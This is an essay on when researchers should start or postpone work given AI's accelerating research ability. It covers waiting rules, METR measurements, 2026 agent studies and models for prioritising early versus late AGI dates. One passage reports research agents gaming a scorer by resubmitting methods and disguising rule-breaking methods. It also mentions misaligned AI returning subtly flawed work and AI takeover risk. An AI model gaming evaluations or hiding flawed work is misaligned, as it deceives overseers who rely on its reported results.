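Users of large computers faced a version of this problem long before AI could do research. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) asked when an astronomer with a fixed budget should buy a computer and start calculating, and when she should wait for a faster one. They assumed the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, the usual statement of Moore's law.

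Let N be the number of months that the calculation would take on today's computer. After a wait of s months, a new computer is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the calculation ends at

finish time = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Each month of waiting costs a month but makes the computer about 3.9% faster. On a 12-month calculation that saves less than half a month, so waiting is a mistake. On a 60-month calculation it saves more than two months. To find the best wait, set the derivative of the finish time to zero:

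1 = N × (ln 2 / 18) × 2^(−s/18)

best s = (18 / ln 2) × ln(N × ln 2 / 18)

Waiting saves time only if the calculation would take more than 18/ln 2 months, or about 26, on a computer bought today. A shorter calculation finishes soonest if it starts at once. For a calculation of 41.2 months, the best plan is to wait a year, then buy a computer and run it for 26 months, which finishes about three months sooner than starting immediately. A ten-year calculation would finish in about five and a half years if the astronomer waited 40 months before starting.

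The rule works for any steady rate of improvement, and the threshold is always about 1.44 times the doubling time. If AI doubled the speed of some kind of research every year, a researcher should put off projects of that kind that would take more than about 17 months. (This is a convenient rule for anybody who would rather not start.)

The case for waiting also depends on a forecast that speed will keep growing. *Simulations* (2012) derives nearly the same formula for physicists and warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. A researcher who waits for a speed-up that never comes has wasted that time. Waiting also delays whatever people would learn from the early work. *Computational Asteroseismology* describes a specialised parallel computer that made a new method of studying stars feasible. Soon after its builders finished it, processors were four times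 as fast, and 16 of them could have matched the whole machine. If the group had waited, it would have had a cheaper computer but started using the method later.

Andrew Kennedy applied the same reasoning to interstellar travel in a 2006 paper on what he called the wait calculation. A crew that leaves too early may find its destination already settled by people who left decades later in a faster ship. Kennedy showed that if the speed of travel grows steadily, there is a departure date that gives the earliest arrival, and crews who leave before it are overtaken.

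Unlike the crew, a researcher can move half-finished work onto faster tools. The astronomer in Gottbrath and colleagues' paper should sometimes wait because she can afford only one computer. If she could transfer the calculation to every new machine at no cost, she would always finish soonest by starting now. The chemist's case usually falls between these two, because she can switch to a better AI system cheaply but can't get back the months she has spent doing by hand what it could do in a day. So the strongest reason for her to put off a project is that she has something else worth doing first.

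### A task horizon is not a speed

METR's task horizon, a well-known measure of AI progress, can't replace Moore's law in this rule because it doesn't measure how fast a model works. It measures how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with about a 50% success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. Those are human hours, and the model might need twenty minutes or two days for the same work.

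The chemist can't replace the 18 months in her calculation with the horizon's doubling time, because doubling the horizon doesn't halve the time a given project takes. If the horizon doubles every four months, that substitution would give a threshold of less than 6 months and lead her to put off almost everything. AI may be unable to do her project at all while it is far beyond the horizon, then finish it in an afternoon once the horizon has passed it. The months-gained calculation suits this kind of jump better, because it requires only an arrival date and a working time. The horizon can help her guess the date, but she should allow for real projects being messier than test tasks, and for a 50% success rate being too low for a paper that one bad step can ruin.

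METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, which comes closer to measuring speed. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* puts the figure at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks. METR thought progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly to assist their work, not to replace it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

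In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, a few employees put the effect far higher, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Such estimates deserve little weight. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The two figures also measure different things, because people can write code 12 times as fast without speeding up the improvement of the company's models nearly as much. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up research.

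Even the figure of 1.9 doesn't belong in the waiting rule, because it compares the pace of progress in two periods at one AI company. The chemist would need to know how quickly AI is speeding up work like hers, and none of METR's data comes from a chemistry laboratory.

### What AI agents managed in 2026

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on very different kinds of research. It beat ideas from experienced people in one study and failed badly in the other.

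In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct known faults in small language models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each of ten faults, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could build on one another's results. They read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed training methods, and ran each method for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored each method on three to five public tests. The score measured how much of the original model's gap to perfect performance the method closed, averaged across the tests so that failing to improve on any one of them made the total zero.

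The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on tests the agents had never seen. For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, who had each published on at least one of the faults, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers attempted, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and read the result as support for having people design the tests while agents search for methods. That proposal is worth taking seriously partly because an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic and were testing its model, but the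 team has released its code and benchmarks for others to check.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions that came with no score. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model is working with data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, and scored one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

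The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But they lacked judgement. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned these ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents had AI review their drafts, and the reviews found many of the flaws that the authors later identified, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

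Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, and the result may not hold for long. Their most important caveat for routine research is that the findings might not apply to incremental questions that need less creativity. A researcher whose next paper follows an established design may be doing work closer to Chen and colleagues' task than to open-ended research. If she can judge her success by a standard measure, AI agents may already be able to do the computational part quickly.

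In September Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which grades each piece of the company's AI research from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share at AL4, where Claude does most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic based these figures on its own Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

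Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the index as the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. If the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

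OpenAI made a similar claim that month in *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Both companies chose which figures to release, and *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, observes that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

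In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that allows software to check each step. That check doesn't require trusting OpenAI, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the result stated in the manuscript. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The number of new theorems that mathematicians accept could therefore be smaller than 722.

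### Leaving work for AI to finish

In the months-gained calculation, a half-finished project saved very little time once AI arrived. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that it may still be valuable, because future AI researchers will need directions, and people can only direct them towards ideas that somebody already understands well enough to explain. Partial progress gives people more good directions to choose from, even in a field where finishing the work themselves would take decades. Without it, they would have to rely more on AI's own judgement about what to study.

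Nesov's argument is about agent foundations, the theoretical study of goals and decision-making in systems such as advanced AI. This research has few immediate uses, so people who expect AGI soon often think there isn't time for it. His argument requires only a period in which AI can do useful research and people can still tell it what to work on, so it applies even if AGI is certain to come soon.

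Readers disputed both the size of the benefit and whether that period will be usable. One accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still cut the value of such work by a factor of ten. Work on it also takes time away from policy and the safety of existing systems. The same reader worried that a flawed research programme could entrench bad ideas in the AI's work, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe the argument. Another objected that an AI system that nobody has aligned can't be trusted to finish alignment research. This is a serious difficulty, because a misaligned system could return flawed work that looks sound.

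Commenters also disagreed about who will direct the AI. One thought the leaders of AI companies would decide what their systems worked on, so researchers should concentrate on making their ideas credible to those leaders. Another replied that companies sell access to nearly their best models, and researchers can use those. Others doubted this would last, because companies might keep most of their computing power for themselves or restrict powerful models for security reasons. And if progress accelerates, a public model 90 days behind the best could be far less capable.

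Chen and colleagues began 30 runs with an idea from one of the human researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, which seems to count against Nesov's view. However, all the agents had read a survey of existing research. When Chen and colleagues left the survey out in one test, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition had only one run, so the difference may be chance, but it suggests that accumulated human research was useful even though one new suggestion wasn't.

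The agents also had public tests that defined success, and agent foundations has nothing comparable. The most useful thing to leave for a future AI researcher may therefore be a precise statement of the problem and a way to recognise a good answer. One commenter on Nesov's post similarly ranked a framework for verifying an approach above most other preparations. Such preparation is useful in ordinary disciplines too, but the stakes are lower. If AI chooses a poor direction in battery chemistry, it wastes some time and money, whereas in alignment people might trust a dangerous system because of the result.

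### Which routine work keeps its value

An 18-month battery ageing test takes 18 months whoever runs it, which considerably changes the calculation of months gained. For example, two projects might each take the chemist 24 months. The first consists entirely of analysing existing data, which AI could do in 2 months. The second needs 18 months of ageing tests followed by 6 months of analysis, and AI can shorten only the analysis, to half a month. In either project, she hands over the remaining analysis as soon as the AI arrives.

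| AI arrives in | Months gained, analysis only | Months gained, ageing tests and analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 | 6 |
| 18 months | 1.5 | 18 |
| 36 months | 14 | 30.5 |

If the AI comes within 18 months, starting the ageing tests now gives her a head start equal to the time she would otherwise have spent waiting for it. A commenter on Nesov's post makes this argument for research on human ageing, much of which consists of recording very slow changes. AI that could solve the problem would still need those records. The head start would shrink if AI could reliably speed up the tests or replace them with simulations, but somebody would probably still need slow measurements to show that the shortcut worked.

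New data should generally stay useful longer than new analysis of old data, because AI can't go back in time to take measurements. The chemist can make her data more valuable by keeping the raw measurements, including those from cells that failed, and recording how she made them. A future AI could redo her statistics in minutes, but it couldn't recover a temperature she never wrote down.

Choosing problems and deciding what would settle them also look durable for now, because this is where Kirgis and colleagues' agents were weakest. Ord told Wiblin in July that mathematics has infinitely many true statements, and somebody has to pick out the interesting ones. Mathematicians also build new theories, and nobody could have asked the questions of information theory before Claude Shannon invented it. The October manuscripts count against this only if the model chose its problems as well as solving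 them. Still, judgement is risky to rely on for a whole career, since two rejected papers show only what agents couldn't do in mid-2026.

Checking may become scarcer as AI produces more results. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August, agents working interactively did six hours of work for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. This is a company's account of itself, and few laboratories use AI so heavily, but the same difficulty will arise wherever people can generate results faster than they can read them. Some of those results will also be dishonest. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts they monitored. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by luck, but a few tried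 to disguise a method that broke the rules.

AI can take over some kinds of checking more easily than others, though. *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which AI reruns a published study from its code and data. AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had more or less mastered the test fifteen months later. A researcher who replicates studies only by rerunning other people's code is therefore in a weak position. Repeating the experiment in the lab, or judging whether it supports the conclusion, is much harder to hand over to AI.

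People develop research judgement partly by doing routine work. Ord warns that a researcher who gives AI a four-hour task saves the time but misses what she would have learned by doing it. She might reasonably do some of the analysis herself, even when AI is quicker, if it teaches her to notice wrong answers.

The routine work most exposed to AI is standard analysis of existing data, literature surveys, software, and proofs of problems already stated precisely. Much of it is still worth doing. If a colleague needs a two-week analysis next month, the researcher should start it today, with as much help from AI as they can check. Researchers should postpone larger projects of this kind, and a commenter on Nesov's post recommends leaving engineering-heavy work until engineering takes little effort. That advice is stronger now than it was in 2025 because Kirgis and colleagues' agents succeeded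 at engineering.

Most projects contain several kinds of work, so the chemist may be able to reorder the work in hers rather than drop it. If her electrolyte study includes long ageing tests, she should start those first and leave the analysis software until the data are nearly ready.

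## Whether work counts for more if AGI comes soon

The chemist's third worry was about leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort does if AGI arrives at a given date. Starting the ageing tests first makes sense on any timeline, but the battery data won't do more good if AGI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2040. Once she has allowed for an early arrival and for AI doing the work later, the leverage of ordinary chemistry barely depends on the date. The leverage of work meant to affect how AI turns out may depend on it heavily, and the arguments below apply only to that work.

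Some work in a few other subjects may also count for more if AGI comes soon. A virologist's work on defences against engineered pandemics, for example, might matter most after AI makes such pathogens easier to design and before anything reliably stops them. Researchers in any subject may also decide that AI safety is more urgent than their current work. That could be a reason for a battery chemist to change fields, but it doesn't make a paper on electrolytes more valuable.

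Suppose a former student of the chemist's now works on AI safety. She could spend next year adapting a lie detector to the AI systems in use today, or she could start on a theory of honesty for systems that nobody has designed yet. The detector matters mostly if AGI comes soon, and the theory mostly if it comes late. To compare them, she multiplies the chance of each arrival date by how much good the project suited to that date would do. If AGI has a 20% chance of coming early and an 80% chance of coming late, the detector is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good in the early case as the theory would in the late one.

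### Why the date could matter

The main argument for focusing on scenarios where AGI comes soon is neglectedness, meaning that safety problems will receive less effort from others before people have to solve them. If AGI comes later, governments and people who are now at school will have time to join in, so a year of one safety researcher's work will be a much smaller share of the total.

People can also see the near future more clearly. Levin points out in the newsletter Multiplier that if AGI comes soon, we probably already know which companies and countries will build it, roughly how, and under which political leaders. Ord writes in an essay for Forethought that by 2035, a burst bubble may have ruined today's leading AI companies and China may make its own advanced chips. The technology could also be unfamiliar, since large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. Work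 done long before the situation it is meant for becomes clear tends to lose some of its usefulness, an effect called nearsightedness.

On the other side, if AGI comes late, small efforts have more time to grow. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies many AI safety researchers and funders, has grown 10% to 25% a year. Ten years at those rates would multiply its size by 2.6 to 9.3. But growth also makes the problem less neglected, so it can support either side, depending on whether the researcher's own work helps cause the growth.

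Some work, such as an international treaty, needs several steps in sequence and can succeed only if AGI arrives late enough to complete them. A later arrival also gives young people time to gain influence. A reader commenting on Ord's essay for Forethought was relieved to find a case for late dates, because people who are too young or have too few resources can do little about an early arrival except act in desperation. Political options may also widen with time. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters.

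The level of danger matters as well, but it can favour either date. Suppose each unit of effort multiplies the odds of a good outcome by the same factor, such as 1.1. If the chance of a good outcome is 50%, this raises it by about 2.4 percentage points. If the chance is 5% or 95%, it rises by less than half a point. Two people who agree about when AGI is likely to arrive could therefore have reason to prioritise different dates. Someone who thinks an early arrival has a 50% chance of going well, and a late one almost certainly will, should work on the early one, but should work on the late one if they think it has the 50% chance and an early arrival is nearly hopeless.

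### Two models from 2015

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) tried to weigh some of these arguments numerically. He compared safety work for the case where roughly human-level general AI arrives "soon", within 20 years, with safety work for the case where it arrives "later", in the 50 years after that.

The value of a little extra work on either problem is the chance that people will face the problem, p, multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it, m. With S for soon and L for later:

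value of soon work / value of later work = p(S)/p(L) × m(S)/m(L)

To estimate m, Cotton-Barratt assumed that returns are logarithmic. Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so solving it might take a hundred researcher-years or ten thousand. If that uncertainty is spread evenly across orders of magnitude, each doubling of the total work should add about the same chance of success. For example, if going from 100 to 200 researcher-years adds 5 percentage points, going from 1,000 to 2,000 also adds about 5, so each extra researcher-year adds a tenth as much. In general, if the chance of success is a constant plus k × ln(x), where x is the total work, one more unit adds about k/x.

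Let r be the total work that a problem will receive before people need the solution, and n the usefulness of a unit of work done today, after allowing for nearsightedness. Then m is proportional to n/r, and the first model becomes:

value of soon work / value of later work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Cotton-Barratt asked a few colleagues at the institute for their guesses. The table includes a fourth ratio, h(L)/h(S), which compares the work already done on each problem. Only his second model uses this ratio.

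| Ratio | Guesses | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of soon to chance of later, p(S)/p(L) | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Usefulness of today's work, soon to later, n(S)/n(L) | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the time people need it, later to soon, r(L)/r(S) | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later to soon, h(L)/h(S) | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. By this estimate, extra work on the soon problem is about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, even though the colleagues thought the soon problem only about a fifth as likely.

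That model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do afterwards. The second model goes to the opposite extreme, where work attracts more work. If somebody raises the total work done so far by 1%, the total stays 1% higher than it would have been at every later date. With logarithmic returns, a 1% rise adds k × ln(1.01) to the chance of success whether the total is large or small. The arrival date and the eventual crowd of researchers therefore drop out. What matters is how large a share one unit adds to the work already done, which is 1/h:

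value of soon work / value of later work = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Now the medians give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the sooner one.

The answer flips because the two models have different thresholds for how likely an early arrival must be, and the colleagues' median of 0.22 lies between them. In the first model, the later problem will receive ten times as much work, and today's work is less well aimed at it. Together these factors favour soon work by 15 to 1, so it counts for more if an early arrival is at least a fifteenth as likely as a later one. In the second, an extra unit of work on the later problem keeps growing with the field, and soon work has an advantage of only 3 to 1, so an early arrival must be at least a third as likely.

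The safety researcher can compare her own timeline with these thresholds. If she redefines "soon" as the next three years and "later" as the seven after that, the short view gives a ratio of 40 to 35, or 1.1, and both models favour work on early arrivals. The ratio is 10 to 33, or 0.30, on the broad view and 3 to 17, or 0.18, on the slow view, so the models still disagree in those cases. These results assume the other inputs still hold, which is doubtful after eleven years and with much shorter periods. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected people avoided work on early arrivals because it would probably look like a waste of time afterwards. In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord worried that people in AI safety might be relying too heavily on an early arrival. If they are, early arrivals are less neglected than the 2015 guesses imply.

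The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest guess for every input and about 150 with the highest. No single colleague necessarily held either combination, but Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion. He thought the truth lay somewhere between his models and that they weakly supported more work on scenarios where AGI arrives early. His more robust conclusion was that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, so an excellent opportunity in one will often beat a typical opportunity in the other.

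The first model depends on the average of 1/r, which differs from 1 divided by the average of r. If the later problem is equally likely to receive 2 or 20 times as much work as the soon one, the average ratio is 11, but an extra unit of later work is worth as much as if the ratio were only 3.6. Uncertainty about how crowded the field will become therefore strengthens the case for later work. The result can also change because logarithmic returns describe a problem of unknown difficulty. If the theory of honesty clearly needs at least 50 researcher-years and only 20 are available before 2028, one more year of work on it won't help if AGI arrives in 2028, however neglected it is.

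### Whether the future is worth as much at every date

Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if the future it saves is good. Forethought's January note bases its comparison on this point. It considers three dates for the full automation of AI research, an earlier threshold than AGI: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It leaves aside how likely each date is.

The note separates two ways of doing good:

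takeover impact = cut in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

trajectory impact = gain in the value of a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

The lie detector mainly has takeover impact. Work to stop a small group from using AI to seize power has trajectory impact, because it improves the future people get if they keep control of AI.

Mia and Will, who wrote the note, each estimated the value of a future without takeover as the chance of a nearly best possible future. They split this chance into four conditions that all have to hold. Each percentage below assumes the conditions listed before it hold. Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control almost all of the world's resources.

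| Condition | Mia: 2027, 2035, 2045 | Will: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16.0%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can strike bargains | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21, 0.27, 0.16 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.042 |

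Will's figures are far lower than Mia's, mainly because he thinks good enough values are rare, but only the ratios between dates matter here. On the note's rounded figures, averting a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 for Mia, and 1.54 times as much for Will. If the safety researcher could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point with AGI in 2035, she would have to cut it by about 1.3 points (Mia) or 1.5 points (Will) with AGI in 2027 to do as much good.

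The note wrongly gives Mia's result for 2045 as 0.14, when her four factors multiply to 0.157. Will's multiply to 0.042 instead of the printed 0.043, which could be rounding. With Mia's error corrected, her result for 2035 is about 1.75 times her result for 2045, instead of 1.93 times. She still ranks 2035 first, 2027 second and 2045 third.

The middle date comes out best because the earliest and latest dates each have a different main danger. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, progress may accelerate so suddenly that one company or government can seize power before anyone responds. Mia and Will think that by 2045 China is about as likely as the United States to lead, and that extreme concentration of power is much more likely under Chinese leadership. The ranking depends heavily on this judgement. They had expected later dates to look best, and they say that a slightly different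 model, or repeating the exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first.

Their ratios are also small compared with the uncertainty about neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues guessed that the later problem would receive from 1.4 to 30 times as much work, and a factor of 1.3 or 1.5 makes little difference within a range that wide. The researcher should think about what kind of future her work would protect, but the estimates in the table could change her decision only if it were already close.

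Forethought suggests that researchers and policymakers who already know the field focus on early AGI dates, and that funders focus closer to 2035. These researchers and policymakers can start at once, and such people will be scarce if AGI comes soon. Forethought finds it plausible that they could reduce risk enough in a 2027 scenario to outweigh the better future in a 2035 scenario. Money is hard to spend well in a hurry, because new organisations need time to hire and nobody can train researchers in a few months. If AI progress is slower, funders may also have longer to pay for AI systems to do safety research, and they could expand that quickly.

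For trajectory impact, the note tentatively favours AGI dates around 2045. A takeover seems less likely by then, so the improved future is more likely to happen, and people will have had longer to work out what would improve it. But the people trying to improve it may have less influence. Many people who worry about AI safety work at or with today's leading companies, which will give them little influence if a government project or a Chinese company takes the lead.

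The note's advice is incomplete because it leaves out probabilities. If the safety researcher thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, Mia's ratio of 1.3 becomes 2.6. The detector is then the better choice only if it cuts risk 2.6 times as much in the 2027 scenario as the alternative does in the 2035 scenario.

### Counting decisions instead of dates

People will make important decisions about AI both before and after AGI arrives, though forecasts usually treat its arrival as a deadline. Levin therefore proposes in Multiplier that planners forecast when the most important decisions will happen. He starts with figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts about a 25% chance on full automation of AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. Greenblatt's distribution for the decisions is later, with 15% of their importance before 2029 and 40% after 2036.

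Levin then multiplies each period's share by an estimate of leverage. He uses 3 for the years before 2029, 1 for the next two periods, and 1/3 for the years after 2036. The earliest years get the highest estimate because he considers them more neglected and easier to foresee. The products add up to 103.3, so he divides each by that total to get percentages.

| Period | Importance of decisions | Leverage | Product | Adjusted share |
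|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The multipliers alone move the years before 2029 from the least important period to the most important. Levin took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey of staff at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and he says they may be totally wrong. If they were 1.5, 1, 1 and 2/3, which would still give more weight to early dates, the shares would be 24%, 27%, 21% and 28%, and no period would stand out.

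His method also mixes two kinds of date. The importance figures describe when people make decisions, while the multipliers describe worlds in which AGI arrives at different times. In 2028, for example, people could make a crucial decision about an AI system that already exists, or lay the groundwork for a treaty that matters only in 2036. Both belong to the first period, but the argument from neglectedness is much stronger for the decision about the existing system. A more careful version would give each decision its own multiplier, though nobody has the data to estimate them.

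Even so, this kind of calculation explains how someone can focus on an early arrival without thinking it likely. *The Game Board has been Flipped*, a post from January 2025, suggests that a 30% chance of arrival within four years could be enough to make that scenario a top priority. That requires early work to have at least 70/30, or about 2.3 times, the leverage of later work. Levin's factor of 3 is above that threshold, but a factor of 1.5 is well below it.

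### A window of months

By late 2026, some people in AI safety thought the important period was much shorter than Levin's first one. They expected that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI would greatly accelerate AI research during 2027 and superintelligence would have about an even chance of arriving by early 2028. They thought the leading company might not solve alignment in that time. In many of the cases where it failed, they argued, people could avoid a catastrophe only by sharply slowing or pausing AI development within the next 6 to 12 months.

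If they are right, most people without technical skills should drop plans that pay off later than that. These people could instead try to persuade AI companies to slow down or lobby California to require it. If an incident much worse than the July attack on Hugging Face occurred, they could also press the federal government to respond. Technical researchers could develop ways to measure AI progress and the use of computing power, which a pause would depend on, or investigate signs that current systems are dangerous.

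Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* gives a similar deadline. He thinks AI might be able to do essentially all the work of developing its successors by the summer of 2027, so any measure to delay or slow this has to be in place within three to six months, or nine at most. He bases his practical case on California, where the governor's office has proposed letting the state cap the computing power a company devotes to automated AI research. The plan isn't law yet, but the incoming governor supports it and the legislature returns on 7 December. Wiblin expects that companies may challenge it in court.

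Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, extends the appeal to people outside AI safety, including some who already do valuable work on global health or animal welfare. She argues that next year could be the last in which most people can make a difference, although she admits there might be more time.

How far this should move the safety researcher depends on her timeline. Suppose a campaign helps only if AGI arrives within two years, while a slower project takes three years to pay off and helps if AGI arrives between then and year ten. On the broad view, the chances of AGI arriving in those two windows are 6.5% and 33%, so the campaign has to do about five times as much good in its window as the project does in its own. On the short view, the chances are 25% and 35%, so it has to do only 1.4 times as much. A factor of five isn't absurd, since Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave a median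 of ten for the difference in total work alone. But she would also need to believe that the campaign could succeed in months, and legislatures don't act faster because an issue is neglected. If she thinks the point of no return comes well before AGI, using a timeline for that point would make the early window more likely.

In July, before these deadlines appeared, Ord argued for work on a mixture of timeframes. He told Wiblin that he was very worried about an early arrival and that governments give it far too little attention. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he accepts that work on early dates is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the time when society is least ready. But he rejects advice that everyone should do it, because a community needs somebody working on each plausible timeframe. He thinks people who are well placed to act now should do so, but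 that someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't abandon it.

His reply is strong against a general rule but weaker against a specific claim about 2027. A community that needs some people preparing for each possible arrival date could still have too few preparing for the earliest, particularly if new evidence since July has made an early arrival more likely. Nobody seems to have counted how AI safety workers divide their time between early and late dates. Ord admits in his Forethought essay that he doesn't know the whole portfolio of work, and Levin suspects the current division is fairly close to the one his weights imply.

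### Whether the work still helps if AGI comes late

The campaign would probably keep some value after two years, although the comparison with the slower project gave it none. A commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought argues that most people should focus on early dates, partly because such work usually still helps if AGI comes late and rarely does much harm. The commenter thinks work designed for late dates is less useful if AGI comes early. For example, the lie detector would give researchers experience and data they could use on later systems, while an unfinished theory would be little help in 2028. Forethought also notes that direct work aimed at an early arrival builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if AGI takes longer.

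Levin adds that research aimed at distant dates is at a disadvantage, because other people will have time to do it and because researchers have to guess what AI development will look like.

Another reader replied that the belief that AGI will come soon has already done harm. The reader argued that Anthropic and other companies have used it to justify getting to the forefront of AI so that they can make it safe, and have then pushed the forefront forward. In the next reply, someone objected that the advice wasn't aimed at AI companies, whose employees have no real power to slow them down. Another commenter answered that people choose to work there and could choose not to. None of them settled how much of the race between companies comes from fear that AGI will come soon and how much from money.

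Work on an early arrival can also damage reputations. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that if such work grew large and sounded confident, it could look silly when AGI failed to appear, which might make it harder to win attention for a later arrival. Ord now shares this worry and adds that people may compromise their principles to please whichever politicians or companies are in charge at the time. A campaign that tells legislators 2027 is the last chance is more exposed to these risks than the lie detector.

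The size of this effect deserves more discussion than it has received. Suppose a short-horizon project does 1 unit of good if AGI arrives within three years, assuming the project is ready in time, and t units if AGI arrives later, where t is negative if the project turns out to be harmful. If p is the chance that AGI arrives within three years, the project's expected good is p + (1 − p) × t.

| Good done if AGI comes later, t | Short view | Broad view | Slow view |
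|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| −0.2 | 0.28 | −0.08 | −0.16 |

If half the project's value carries over, late AGI arrivals account for 0.45 of its 0.55 expected value on the broad view. The detector would then be a good choice largely for reasons unrelated to AGI coming soon. But if a late arrival would make the project modestly harmful, its expected value is negative on both the broad and the slow view. Only someone with a timeline close to the short view can safely ignore this possibility. For anyone else, it is worth spending an afternoon considering how the project would look in 2035 before starting it.

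### Work that cannot be hurried

A popular rule that combines these arguments is to do short-horizon work first and turn to long-horizon work once it is clear that there is time for it. The reasoning is that if AGI comes soon, people have to do the relevant work now, and if it comes late, they will have time to do the rest later.

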